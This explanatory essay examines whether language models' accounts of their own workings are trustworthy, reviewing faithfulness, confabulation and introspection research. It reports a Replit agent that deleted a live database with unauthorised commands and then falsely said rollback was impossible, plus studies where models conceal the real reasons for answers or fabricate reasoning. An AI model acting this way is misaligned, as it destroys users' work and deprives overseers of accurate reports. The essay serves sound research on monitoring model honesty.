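A model that has behaved a certain way earlier in a conversation may keep behaving that way. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured this for refusals, sycophancy (going along with the user's opinion) and wrong answers. They simulated conversations by asking a model a series of related questions and recorded whether each reply showed the behaviour.

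Their measure adds two probabilities:

T = P(behaviour now | behaviour last time) + P(no behaviour now | no behaviour last time)

If the last reply makes no difference, the first probability is the overall rate p and the second is 1 − p, so T is 1. A higher T means the model tends to continue as before. On one set of requests, for example, models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and complied 67% of the time after complying, so T was 1.57.

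The researchers also averaged the activations at the first token of each answer, separately for answers with and without the behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. For each behaviour, the table gives T for the two datasets, averaged over three open models, and the range of angles.

| Behaviour | T | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.57 and 1.59 | 34–67° |
| Sycophancy | 1.14 and 1.33 | 15–28° |
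| Wrong answers | 1.12 and 1.13 | 6–14° |

Across all models and datasets, the persistence of a behaviour had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the size of the angle. When a model switched from one behaviour to the other, its activations turned on average only 77% of the way from the old behaviour's average to the new one's, as if they kept a trace of the previous reply. Simhi and colleagues call this a "geometric trap".

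The name suggests more than the experiment shows. Neighbouring questions were similar, so a request that deserved a refusal was likely to follow another such request, and a model with no memory of its last reply could still score above 1. When the researchers shuffled the questions, behaviour became much less persistent, even though the angles stayed about the same. They attribute this to the lack of a coherent topic, but we would also expect it if the similarity of neighbouring questions had caused some of the persistence.

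A further test on Llama-3.1-8B deals with this better by comparing the model's replies to the same questions after different kinds of previous reply. T was between 1.03 and 1.20 in this test, so earlier behaviour still had an influence, though apparently a smaller one. The figures aren't fully comparable, because this test used one model and only questions to which its replies had varied.

This study didn't test whether changing the activations would stop the behaviour, so the angle may accompany the persistence without causing it. The persistence also doesn't require a lasting internal state, because the model can attend to its earlier refusals in the context. The most recent reply had the strongest influence, but the two before it also had some.

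GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed similar persistence for sycophancy and wrong answers, with T between 0.99 and 1.40. The researchers could observe only these models' replies, so it is unknown whether their activations follow the same pattern.

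## Why a model's account of its own workings is weak evidence

Probes and interventions take a lot of work, and outside researchers can't use them on models whose activations they can't see. Asking the model is much easier, but how strong its answer is as evidence depends on what the question is about.

The user in the restaurant search could ask what was said, for example "Which area did I want first?" Anyone can check the answer against the transcript. The user could also ask what the model would do, such as whether it would keep recommending cheap places if the area changed to the south, and check the answer by changing the area. But if the user asks how the model keeps track of the area, neither the transcript nor a trial can show whether the answer is right. A model that keeps a running summary and a model that looks up old messages could give the same recommendations, and further questions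 only produce more text of the same kind.

An AI agent made all three kinds of statement after an accident in July 2025. The agent, from Replit, which sells tools for building software, deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying the agent out. According to Fortune (2025), it admitted to running unauthorised commands, which a record of its commands could confirm. It also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. In Lemkin's own account, quoted by LatestLY, the agent said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. A description of the feature in The Stack lists database changes among the things a rollback restores.

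The agent also said that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. A rollback could not test this claim. The idea isn't absurd, since Sofroniew and colleagues made Claude cheat more often by amplifying its "desperate" vector. But there is no sign that anyone examined the Replit agent's activations, and an apologetic person might write "I panicked", so the model could have produced the phrase whatever had happened inside it.

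Models can also be wrong about their behaviour in less dramatic ways. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' answers to a questionnaire about themselves with ratings of what they wrote. The questionnaire had high internal reliability (at least 0.93 out of 1), so the models described themselves consistently. But on a trait close to helpfulness, their self-descriptions correlated with human ratings at only 0.18. They correlated with other language models' ratings at 0.53, so a researcher who used only those ratings would have thought the self-descriptions fairly accurate.

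A model's self-description can also seem more accurate than it is when the model describes itself and then acts in the same conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) points out that the question can work as a weak instruction. For example, asking a model whether it respects budgets also reminds it to respect them.

### The argument step by step

With a question about mechanism there is no behaviour to compare the answer with, so everything depends on where the answer comes from. The case for giving it little weight runs as follows:

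1. The answer is text that the model generates, like any other reply.
2. The training text contains many accounts of how people and machines keep track of things, which can supply a plausible answer.
3. Developers train chat models to describe themselves in particular ways.
4. The wording of the question makes some answers more likely than others.
5. Together, these influences could produce much the same answer whatever the mechanism.
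6. The answer therefore does little to show which mechanism the model has.

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) uses the first premise to argue for the stronger conclusion in its title. When a user asks for an explanation of an earlier output, the model simply runs again and predicts more tokens. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to explain. This argument assumes that the model has no access to information about the earlier processing when it writes the explanation. But a transformer can use the keys and values computed for earlier tokens, so some of that information may be available. The first premise shows only that an explanation has no special authority just because the model wrote it.

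Training on human accounts of thinking rewards a model for predicting what a person would write about their own mind, which doesn't require the model to examine itself. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its description included brainstorming, picturing the animals on the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times, although it had no way to read anything aloud. Another part of the description, "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants", could loosely describe activations that represent elephants. Comșa and Shanahan still consider imitation of human writers by far the most plausible explanation.

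There is less direct evidence for the third premise. One possible mechanism suggested in the questionnaire study is that developers' training produces a coherent picture of a helpful assistant without making the model's behaviour match it, but the study did not isolate the effect of training.

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) provides experimental support for the fourth premise. A model was given a tool whose description implied that using it would bring relief. The description changed how unpleasant the model reported its task to be, although the state of the task was the same. The question in the restaurant search, "How do you keep track of all this?", is also leading because it presupposes that the model keeps track.

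A model can also explain something it never did when a user's question presupposes that it did. The blog AI Weirdness describes new conversations in which the user complained to ChatGPT about made-up advice from an earlier chat. ChatGPT apologised for recommending a giraffe as chief executive and for approving the trade of a cow for three beans. The model may have been playing along with jokes in those cases, but it also apologised for telling the user to plant radishes too late. It explained this supposed mistake by saying it had given general advice about planting after the last frost, which suits tomatoes and beans better.

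The model had given no advice about radishes, so it had no earlier reasoning to explain. The blogger chose the examples, so they don't show how often this happens. But they do show that a model can give a specific, sensible explanation of a process that never took place, which is enough to support the fifth premise.

### How far the answer should change our minds

Bayes' theorem gives the step from the fifth premise to the conclusion a precise form. Let H be the hypothesis that the model keeps a running summary. After the model claims to keep one, the probability of H should be

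P(H | claim) = P(claim | H) · P(H) / [P(claim | H) · P(H) + P(claim | not H) · P(not H)]

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose we start out undecided, at 50%. Suppose also that a model with a running summary would claim to have one 90% of the time, and a model without one would make the same claim 85% of the time. Then

P(H | claim) = 0.90 × 0.50 / (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.50) = 0.45 / 0.875 ≈ 0.51

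The claim raises the probability that a model has a summary from 50% to only about 51%. A model with a summary would nearly always make the claim, but only 1.06 times as often as a model without one. If models without a summary made the claim 10% of the time, it would raise the probability to 90%.

Asking the model again doesn't help much, because whatever training led to its first answer will probably lead to the later ones too. Ten independent pieces of evidence with this ratio would raise the probability to about 64%, but ten replies from the same model are not independent, so they should raise it by less.

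Nobody has measured the 85%, and someone who thinks models have decent access to their own workings would choose a lower figure. At 45%, the claim would raise the probability to 67%. To find out which figure is closer, researchers need cases where they know something about the mechanism and can compare it with the model's account.

### Comparing the account with the mechanism

Researchers at Anthropic made such a comparison in 2025, when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their method breaks activations down into features, each of which responds to something recognisable, and maps how the features affect one another. The model used two parallel paths, one to estimate the total from the rough sizes of the two numbers and the other to find the last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. It combined the results to get 95.

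The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had traced a different one. They attribute the difference to training, which adjusted the model's weights until it could add, and separately taught it to imitate explanations of addition in its training text.

This was a single sum in a small model, and the tracing method captures only part of the computation. But the researchers had asked how the model got the answer, and anyone who took its reply literally would have been misled, even though a generous reader could take it as a demonstration that 95 is correct.

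The same model did worse when the researchers asked it for the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. When a user supplied an answer to the problem, the model worked backwards to an intermediate step that would lead to that answer. When they changed the user's answer, the model's written steps changed to fit.

### Hints that models don't mention

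Many models write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning could be more trustworthy than an explanation given afterwards, because it can influence the answer. To test whether the reasoning includes what affected the answer, researchers add a hint to a question and, when the model switches to the hinted option, check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar test on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate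 also varied with the kind of hint, as the table shows.

| What the hint tells the model | Reasoning acknowledges it |
|---|---|
| It chose this option in a previous conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

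The case in the first row is the most similar to the restaurant search. A claim about what the model had said earlier could change its answer, but its reasoning usually didn't include that claim as the cause.

The exact rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Classifying the same replies a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

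Users often see only the final answer. A rough keyword search found references to the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select an option, not to explain their choice.

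In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did ask for an explanation. They had three models answer 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, Einstein in this example. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a reason to leave that item out. The share of answers that included the item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason.

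When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models often gave a different reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. They disclosed the inserted reason in 14% to 71% of cases when it was mild, for example that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name, and in 1% to 18% when it was extreme, such as hatred of humans. The researchers apparently also asked the follow-up questions in runs where the item had stayed on the list, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

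Directions in the activations that researchers associate with sycophancy and deception were strongly active while the models gave the false explanations. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models systematically conceal the inserted reason. But someone else wrote that reason, so a model might not treat it as part of its own decision. Whatever the cause, a user who relied on the explanation would have been wrong about why Einstein was missing.

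Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, used probes to look more directly at how models reach their answers. In one task, three small models answered questions such as "Who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse?" For 32% to 54% of the questions, the written reasoning named an intermediate person whom the probe did not find in the activations. The models may have reached these answers by a shortcut, or the probes may have missed the intermediate person.

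Their multiplication task provides better evidence because they trained the probe on the results of an intervention. They altered an intermediate result in the model's written working and checked whether the final sum changed to match. If it didn't, the model had probably recalled the answer without using the working. The probe classified 24% of cases as ones in which Qwen3-8B wrote consistent steps but did not rely on them.

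Hong and colleagues then rewarded the models for correct answers and for written accounts that agreed with the probe. Agreement improved in multiplication because the model started to use the steps it wrote, and in the other tasks because it changed its account to fit what it was already doing. So unreliable accounts are not inevitable in language models, but this training requires measuring the mechanism first.

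### People do this too

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with common-sense theories about what usually causes it, without having observed the actual cause. In one of their studies, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. No shopper gave the pair's position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had mattered.

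The shoppers resemble a model that, when asked about a hint, discusses the merits of the option. But the parallel is limited, and it doesn't make models' accounts more trustworthy. Nisbett and Wilson doubted people's access to the processes behind their judgements, but accepted that people can know what they are paying attention to or feeling. We can't assume that a model has the same kind of access to anything inside it.

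The other difference is that common-sense theories about people are being applied to people. A shopper who guesses why shoppers buy stockings will often be right, because people are similar to one another. A model that applies the same theories to itself may be describing a different kind of system. That would explain why a model's account of writing a poem includes reading it aloud, and why its account of a long conversation includes a summary that the model updates.

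### What a report must do to count as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan propose calling a model's report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects the two. Gemini's description of how it wrote the elephant poem doesn't qualify, because it most likely came from human accounts and had no relevant connection to how Gemini wrote the poem. A correct estimate of the model's temperature setting does qualify. In one example, the temperature was low, and Gemini judged from its recent replies that it was relatively low. The setting had affected the text, which Gemini then used to make its estimate.

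*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets a stricter standard with four criteria. The table applies them to a model that tells the user, "My running summary says you want the centre."

| Criterion | What it requires | How the report could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | The model has no running summary |
| Grounding | If the state were different, the description would change | The summary exists, but the model would give the same report without it |
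| Internality | The connection doesn't run through text the model has already written | The model infers the summary from its last recommendation |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it has the state, beyond being driven by it | The state makes "centre" the likeliest next word, and the model fills it in |

The temperature estimate fails the internality criterion because anyone could make it by reading the same replies. The fourth criterion covers a subtler case, in which a researcher stimulates a model to make it likely to write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model could begin with the stock phrase "I am thinking about" and end with "love" only because the stimulation made that word likely. The report would be correct and would depend on the stimulation, but the model might not have recognised anything about its own state before finishing the sentence.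 Lindsey acknowledges that this criterion is hard to test directly.

When a model gives a textbook answer, it is easy to mistake accuracy for grounding. Suppose the model in the restaurant search had replied, "I am a transformer, and attention lets me use information from your earlier messages." This is true, but the model could have learned it from articles about transformers or from its developer's training. If a researcher blocked attention to the word "north" during this conversation, the model would presumably give the same answer, even though attention could no longer carry information directly from that word. Lindsey makes the same point about a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because of its training.

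This answer does depend on the architecture indirectly, because if the developers had built a different kind of network, they would probably have trained it to give a different description. The answer is then about as reliable as the developers' documentation, which may be very reliable. But developers can't train a model to answer correctly about the running summary, because they haven't settled that question themselves.

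### Are self-descriptions still useful?

The obvious reply is that explanations don't have to be perfect to tell us something. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much they help an observer predict a model's behaviour. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

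gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the gain would be 4 of the remaining 20 percentage points, or 20%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

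Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. A model's explanations and its later answers may instead come from the same learned tendencies, so that one predicts the other without the model examining anything. But in about 5% to 15% of cases, the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, explained its choice in a moral dilemma by a principle of not taking active measures, then took action when the researchers swapped the genders of the people at risk.

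This is good evidence that explanations help users predict what a model would do. If the model's explanation for suggesting Casa Bruno is that the user wanted somewhere cheap, the user can expect a different suggestion after raising the budget. The claim "I keep a running summary" doesn't help the user predict behavior in this way, because a model that looks everything up in the conversation could behave the same way.

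The model's account can still give a researcher a useful hypothesis. The researcher could search for the summary at the reply position, much as Dokme and Heck searched for the user's current wishes. But an engineer's guess would serve just as well, and in both cases the evidence would come from the search. Sarkar also thinks such explanations can serve as arguments that help users examine an output critically, provided the interface makes clear that they don't describe how the model produced it.

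*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) cites a growing body of research to argue that models' self-reports are more than confabulation. That is compatible with the argument here, because self-reports can be weak evidence even if some are true. Concept injection experiments indicate that some reports are grounded, but a user reading an ordinary reply can't tell whether a self-report in it is one of them.

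### A denial is no better

A model's denial that it has an internal state tracking the conversation is no stronger evidence than its claim to keep a running summary, because developers can train a model to give either answer. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually replied, falsely, that it didn't have one, and contrasted itself with "traditional language models".

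Denials of sentience raise the same difficulty. According to *Don't Ask* (2026), Kaiser and Enderby found no clear evidence in models' activations that such denials are untruthful. This finding concerns whether the models represent their denials as false. It can't show that the denials are correct, since a model could represent a mistaken belief about itself as true.

How much a denial should change our minds also depends on how often each kind of model would make it. In the earlier illustration, models with a running summary denied having one 10% of the time, and models without one 15% of the time. A denial would lower the probability that a model has a summary from 50% to 40%. This is a larger shift than a claim to have one would produce, because denials would be rare. Suppose instead that developers had trained these models to deny having inner states, so that 85% of those with a summary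 and 90% of those without one denied it. A denial would then lower the probability only to about 49%.

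## Whether a model can recall its own earlier processing

When a user asks why the model suggested Casa Bruno, the model writes its explanation in a new run, after the one that produced the suggestion. The explanation can be grounded in the earlier run only if something from that run, besides the words it produced, is still available. A common view is that only the words carry over.

### The argument that models forget

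The argument usually goes like this:

1. The interface is stateless, so each request contains only text.
2. The process that led to an earlier reply took place in the model's activations, which are not part of the text.
3. That process is therefore lost by the time the user asks about it.
4. Any explanation the model gives can match the process only by coincidence.

On this view, the model is like a person with no short-term memory who finds a note in their own handwriting and has to guess what they were thinking. If asked "Why Casa Bruno?", the model could honestly answer only that it doesn't remember.

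The first two premises are true of an ordinary chat, but the third doesn't follow from them, because the model can compute the same activations again. If x₁, …, x_t are the tokens up to position t, the activations at that position in layer ℓ are

h_t^ℓ = F_ℓ(x₁, …, x_t)

where the model's weights determine the function F_ℓ. Suppose "Casa" was the 60th token of the conversation. The model chose it using the activations at the 59th. When the user asks for an explanation, the new request starts with the same 59 tokens, so the model arrives at the same activations there, up to rounding. Randomness in the choice of words makes no difference, because it only affects which token the software picks, and the transcript records the pick.

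This holds even if the provider has deleted the key-value cache. The person with the note would be comparable only if rereading it put their brain through the same states as writing it did.

Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, has described how later processing could make use of these states. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) summarise the account in *Latent Introspection*. Information can travel up through the layers at one position, in the residual stream, or across to later positions, through the keys and values. If it has to climb n layers and cross m positions, it can combine these moves in

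C(m + n, n) = (m + n)! / (m! n!)

ways. For two layers and three positions there are 10 routes, and for 30 of each there are about 10¹⁷.

This refutes the claim that a transformer could not access its earlier states even in principle. But the number of routes doesn't measure how much information gets through, because all the routes into a position end in the same fixed-size vector. The number also doesn't show that training has taught the model to use these routes.

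### Replies to the objection

Because of the causal mask, a later question such as "Why Casa Bruno?" can affect how the model uses its earlier activations, but not the activations themselves. This rules out one of several replies from defenders of the forgetting argument, that the model reads the conversation as a whole and so processes the earlier text differently once the question is asked.

Contrary to another reply, earlier tokens keep their positions when a new turn is added, because the turn goes at the end. The 59th token is still the 59th. Inserting or deleting text near the beginning would shift the tokens after it. A new turn does increase the distance between the old tokens and the new question, which may make retrieval harder.

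A better reply is that the model used all its layers to choose "Casa", while a later position at any given layer can only read what earlier positions computed in the layers before it. If information first appears at layer 70 of an 80-layer model, a later token can't read it until layer 71, which leaves ten layers to turn it into an answer. This limits what the model can report, but the earlier positions still get their own pass through every layer, so the later position only has to look up the results. It doesn't have to fit the whole earlier computation into the new one, as the critics sometimes assume it does.

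Training rewards explanations that sound human. This is a good reason to doubt that models use the information, but it isn't evidence about whether it is available to them.

Finally, a model computes activations for text it didn't write the same way it does for text it wrote. If the application had inserted the recommendation of Casa Bruno, the model would still have activations at the preceding token. They would show what the model was inclined to write there, but they would not have produced the recommendation. A model that could read them might detect that it hadn't written the recommendation, and researchers can test whether it does.

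### Where the record breaks

The same activations return only if the same model receives the same text. If the application has replaced the old turns with a summary, the model computes activations for the summary, and the original ones are gone. If the application switches to a different model partway through the conversation, the new model processes the old turns with its own weights. Its activations at "Casa Bruno" may carry a lot of information, but they did not contribute to the choice of restaurant.

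Removing the model's written reasoning, as Anthropic does on older Claude models, also changes the model's internal record of the text that remains. Suppose the model had reasoned about prices and opening hours before recommending Casa Bruno. Once that reasoning is removed, the model can't reread it. Its activations at the words of the recommendation also change, even though the visible conversation is the same, because those words now directly follow the user's message.

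According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, when newer Claude models keep their reasoning, each block of it is tied to everything before it, including the system instructions and all earlier messages. If a developer has changed any of this earlier content, Anthropic returns an error for affected accounts. The developer can choose to drop the block instead, and the model continues without it.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the reasoning disappears. In Hangman, the host thinks of a secret word and the player guesses letters. The researchers had four open models act as host for four turns, then split each game into branches. In one branch, they asked the model for the secret word. In the others, they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the clues. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed in the first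 branch and rejected the others. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

| Model | Reasoning discarded after each turn | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 | 94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12 | 82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 94 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12 | 98 |

A short private note, which the model rewrote at every turn and software put back into the context, worked about as well as keeping all the reasoning (76–100%). But in a second game, where the model played a patient with a secret illness, keeping the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score only from 12% to 16%.

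Baldelli and colleagues also give a proof that a model with only the public transcript can't play properly. Suppose the clues so far fit both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses J. The host must say yes if the word is "jazz" and no if it is "fuzz". The transcript is the same in both cases, so the model assigns the same probabilities to its possible answers, and these can't be right for both words.

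The proof doesn't rule out consistent play by a model that always picks "jazz" in response to the same opening message, because it would compute the same preference again at every turn. The low scores suggest that these models don't reliably do this. They had probably picked a word in their written reasoning, and once that reasoning was removed, the remaining text no longer determined the word.

### Choices that never happened

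A model also can't recall a choice it never made. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a user tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number. Suppose the software always picks the most likely token until this question, so that the text is the same in every game, and then allows some randomness in the answer. If the model answers 7 in one game and 4 in another, it can't have secretly chosen 7 in the first and 4 in the second, because its activations were identical until the final reply.

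*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* calls the mistake of treating the answer as proof of an earlier choice deferred commitment. If the user in the restaurant search says, "Pick a place but don't tell me yet", the model may later name Casa Bruno and add that it had this place in mind all along. That claim is not evidence that the model favoured Casa Bruno from the start, although it may have, since the same text can produce the same strong preference every time.

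Preferences sometimes form before the model states them. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) repeatedly compared how likely Qwen3 models were to answer yes or no as they worked towards an answer. In all the main conditions, the preference settled before the answer appeared, and it usually matched the answer the models went on to give. Claude similarly planned the word "rabbit" before writing its line of verse. Earlier positions can therefore hold information that isn't yet in the text, but it remains unclear whether models consult that information later.

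### Words put in the model's mouth

Lindsey tested this on Claude models by asking them to read a sentence and say whatever word came to mind, but prefilling the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. The model usually answered that it was an accident.

The model could have judged that "bread" was unintended by rereading the sentence and finding the word an odd response, or by checking the word against activations from before the reply, which reflect what it had been about to say. To distinguish these explanations, Lindsey injected a vector for "bread" at the sentence, before the prefilled word. The text stayed the same, but the model now often accepted "bread" as intentional.

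The experiment covered 50 pairs of sentences and words, with several controls. A vector for some other word didn't have the same effect, so the disturbance alone didn't explain the result. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it. The most informative control moved the vector for "bread" to the later question, "Did you mean to say that?" If the vector simply made the model favor "bread", it should have worked there too, but it worked only when injected before the word.

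Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and many of the other models showed it to some degree. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best slightly over halfway through the layers. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads check whether what the model said, represented in the query, matches what it was going to say, represented in the keys.

The model also tried to explain why it had used the word. In one case it confidently gave a plausible reason, and in the "bread" case it started to give one, called it bizarre and backed down. Lindsey had supplied the word, so these reasons were confabulations. The model's answer about whether it meant the word, however, depended on its earlier activations. A user who asks "Did you mean to recommend Casa Bruno?" may therefore get a better-grounded answer than one who asks "Why did you recommend it?"

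A more modest reading of the result is that adding a vector for "bread" at the sentence might make the model treat the sentence as related to bread, so that "bread" looks like a natural response. The model would still be using its earlier activations, but as a record of what the sentence was about rather than what it had intended to say. Lindsey's vectors come from moments when a model is about to talk about the word, which favours the interpretation based on intentions but doesn't establish it.

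### Swapping the record after the reply

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a related effect in Llama-3.1-70B without using concept vectors. They paired a vague request (such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting) with a specific one (such as to describe haggis). The model answered and then had to report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer.

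In one test, the researchers gave the model the vague request and prefilled the reply with "Haggis is". Across five topics, the model's probability of reporting a prefill was between 56% and 99%. When they replaced the stored keys and values at the user's message with those from the specific request, the probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth. The reverse swap made the model deny writing answers it had written without a prefill. This happened for all eight topics they tried, although for some the result depended on when the swap was made.

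The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to look up the stored record and compare it with the answer only when giving its verdict, rather than carrying a memory forward.

The keys and values from "Describe haggis" carry the fact that the user asked about haggis, as well as what G. and Lindsey describe as the model's intended topic. After the swap, the model may therefore only be checking whether the answer fits the request. The result before the swap is harder to explain this way, because the model reported a prefill even though haggis fits a request for any food. It may have compared haggis with the food it would have picked, or just learned that models rarely pick haggis. The five subjects were ones where short prefills reliably triggered detection, so the figures don't show how often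 the model would notice a prefill in general.

G. and Lindsey did rule out one simple explanation, that the model recognises a prefill using an internal signal of how surprising each new token is. This signal partly explains why language models are more confident about the next word when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's. But when the researchers applied only the part of the swap that affected the surprise signal and related ones, the model's verdict stayed the same. The rest of the swap reproduced the full effect.

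### A concept planted in the first turn

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues designed an experiment in which the text could not help at all. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model, and vectors for nine concepts, such as cats, fear and truth. Each trial had four steps:

1. They added a concept vector in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first user message and a fixed, almost empty reply.
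2. They stored the resulting keys and values and removed the vector.
3. They added a second user message asking whether the model detected an injected thought, followed by the prefill "The answer is".
4. They measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

The model wrote nothing while the vector was active, so it couldn't infer the concept from its own output. The transcript was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from the keys and values of the first turn.

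Given only a short description of the experiment, the model assigned "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document summarising Janus's account of how information travels, along with the abstract of Lindsey's study. This raised the probability to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one, so the model became far more sensitive to the injection with very few added false alarms.

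The document's content mattered more than its length. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, an earlier version of the work, vgel (Pearson-Vogel's pen name) replaced the document with meaningless filler of the same length. With a vector for "cat" injected, the probability of "yes" was 53% with the document and 4% with the filler. It was 22% when the prompt included the document but gave the wrong location for the injection.

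The model could also tell some of the concepts apart. The researchers gave it a numbered list of the concepts, in a different order each time, and read its choice near the end of the network. With the document, the choice carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. The model picked "programming" in 99.7% of the trials where that was correct, but it also picked it 43% of the time on average across all nine concepts. It almost never identified cats or bread. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models detect that something was injected without identifying what it was. This dispute affects how to interpret all injection studies.

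To see where the answer formed, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to earlier layers, converting their vectors into word probabilities. The injection ended at layer 42, but it began to raise the probability of "yes" only around layer 48. This effect peaked between layers 58 and 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, and then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. A model can therefore carry a signal that hardly shows in its answer. The researchers suggest that training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, but they didn't test this. The readings from intermediate layers need some caution because vgel found that the probability of "yes" rose somewhat in the late layers even without an injection.

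### Questions that should not have moved

An injection might make the model say yes more often to any question, so the researchers asked unrelated questions after the same injections. The table shows how much the probability of "yes" changed, in percentage points.

| Question | Example | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is clear | "Is the Earth a planet?" | Under 0.2 |
| There is no agreed answer | "Does pineapple belong on pizza?" | 8.0 |
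| The model is often wrong | "Do snakes have eyelids?" | 25.8 |
| Whether a thought was injected | | 39.1 |

The answers to the clear questions rule out a general pull towards "yes". The answers to the confusing questions are more worrying, because an earlier injection should not affect answers about snakes' eyelids. In several conditions, these answers shifted more than the answers about the injection, though not with the explanatory document. An injection may shift any answer the model is uncertain about, which plausibly includes answers about its own activations. However, random vectors of the same size shifted the answers about injection by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for real concepts in the same conditions.

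The researchers also replaced the first turn's keys and values with those from a version of the model that other researchers had trained to write insecure code. Answers about tampering moved by only 0.8 points on average, while answers to questions like the one about pizza moved by 11.9. Given these results, the later paper doesn't present the swap as something the model can detect, although vgel had done so in the blog post. So there is no good evidence that this model can detect when a different model has processed part of its conversation.

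The main experiment refutes the claim that only the words survive, at least while the cache exists. But the planted concept was only in the cache, so deleting the cache would have erased it, and running the model on the transcript again could not have recovered it. In an ordinary chat, by contrast, the text determines everything in the cache. The finding that still applies there is that the model can read more from an earlier turn than its words.

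How well a model's answer reflects that ability varies widely. The researchers scored each model by averaging its accuracy with an injection and its accuracy without one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Without a document | With the explanatory document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

In the larger Qwen model, documents on other subjects helped too, so the explanation of how transformers work was not essential. Llama did well without any document, and the explanation made it worse. After reading that models can introspect, it claimed to detect an injection in 97% of the trials that had none. Its overall score implies that it claimed this in about 73% of the trials that did have one, so under that prompt a "yes" from Llama was slight evidence against an injection.

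## What experiments on introspection show and what they leave open

The experiment with a concept planted in the first turn was a variation on a test Lindsey designed for Claude. In the original, the injection continues while the model replies. The test measures whether a model can report if a particular concept is present in its activations, which is about the simplest thing it could report about itself. Researchers have since repeated the test on many open models, but disagree about what the successes mean.

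### The injected-thought test

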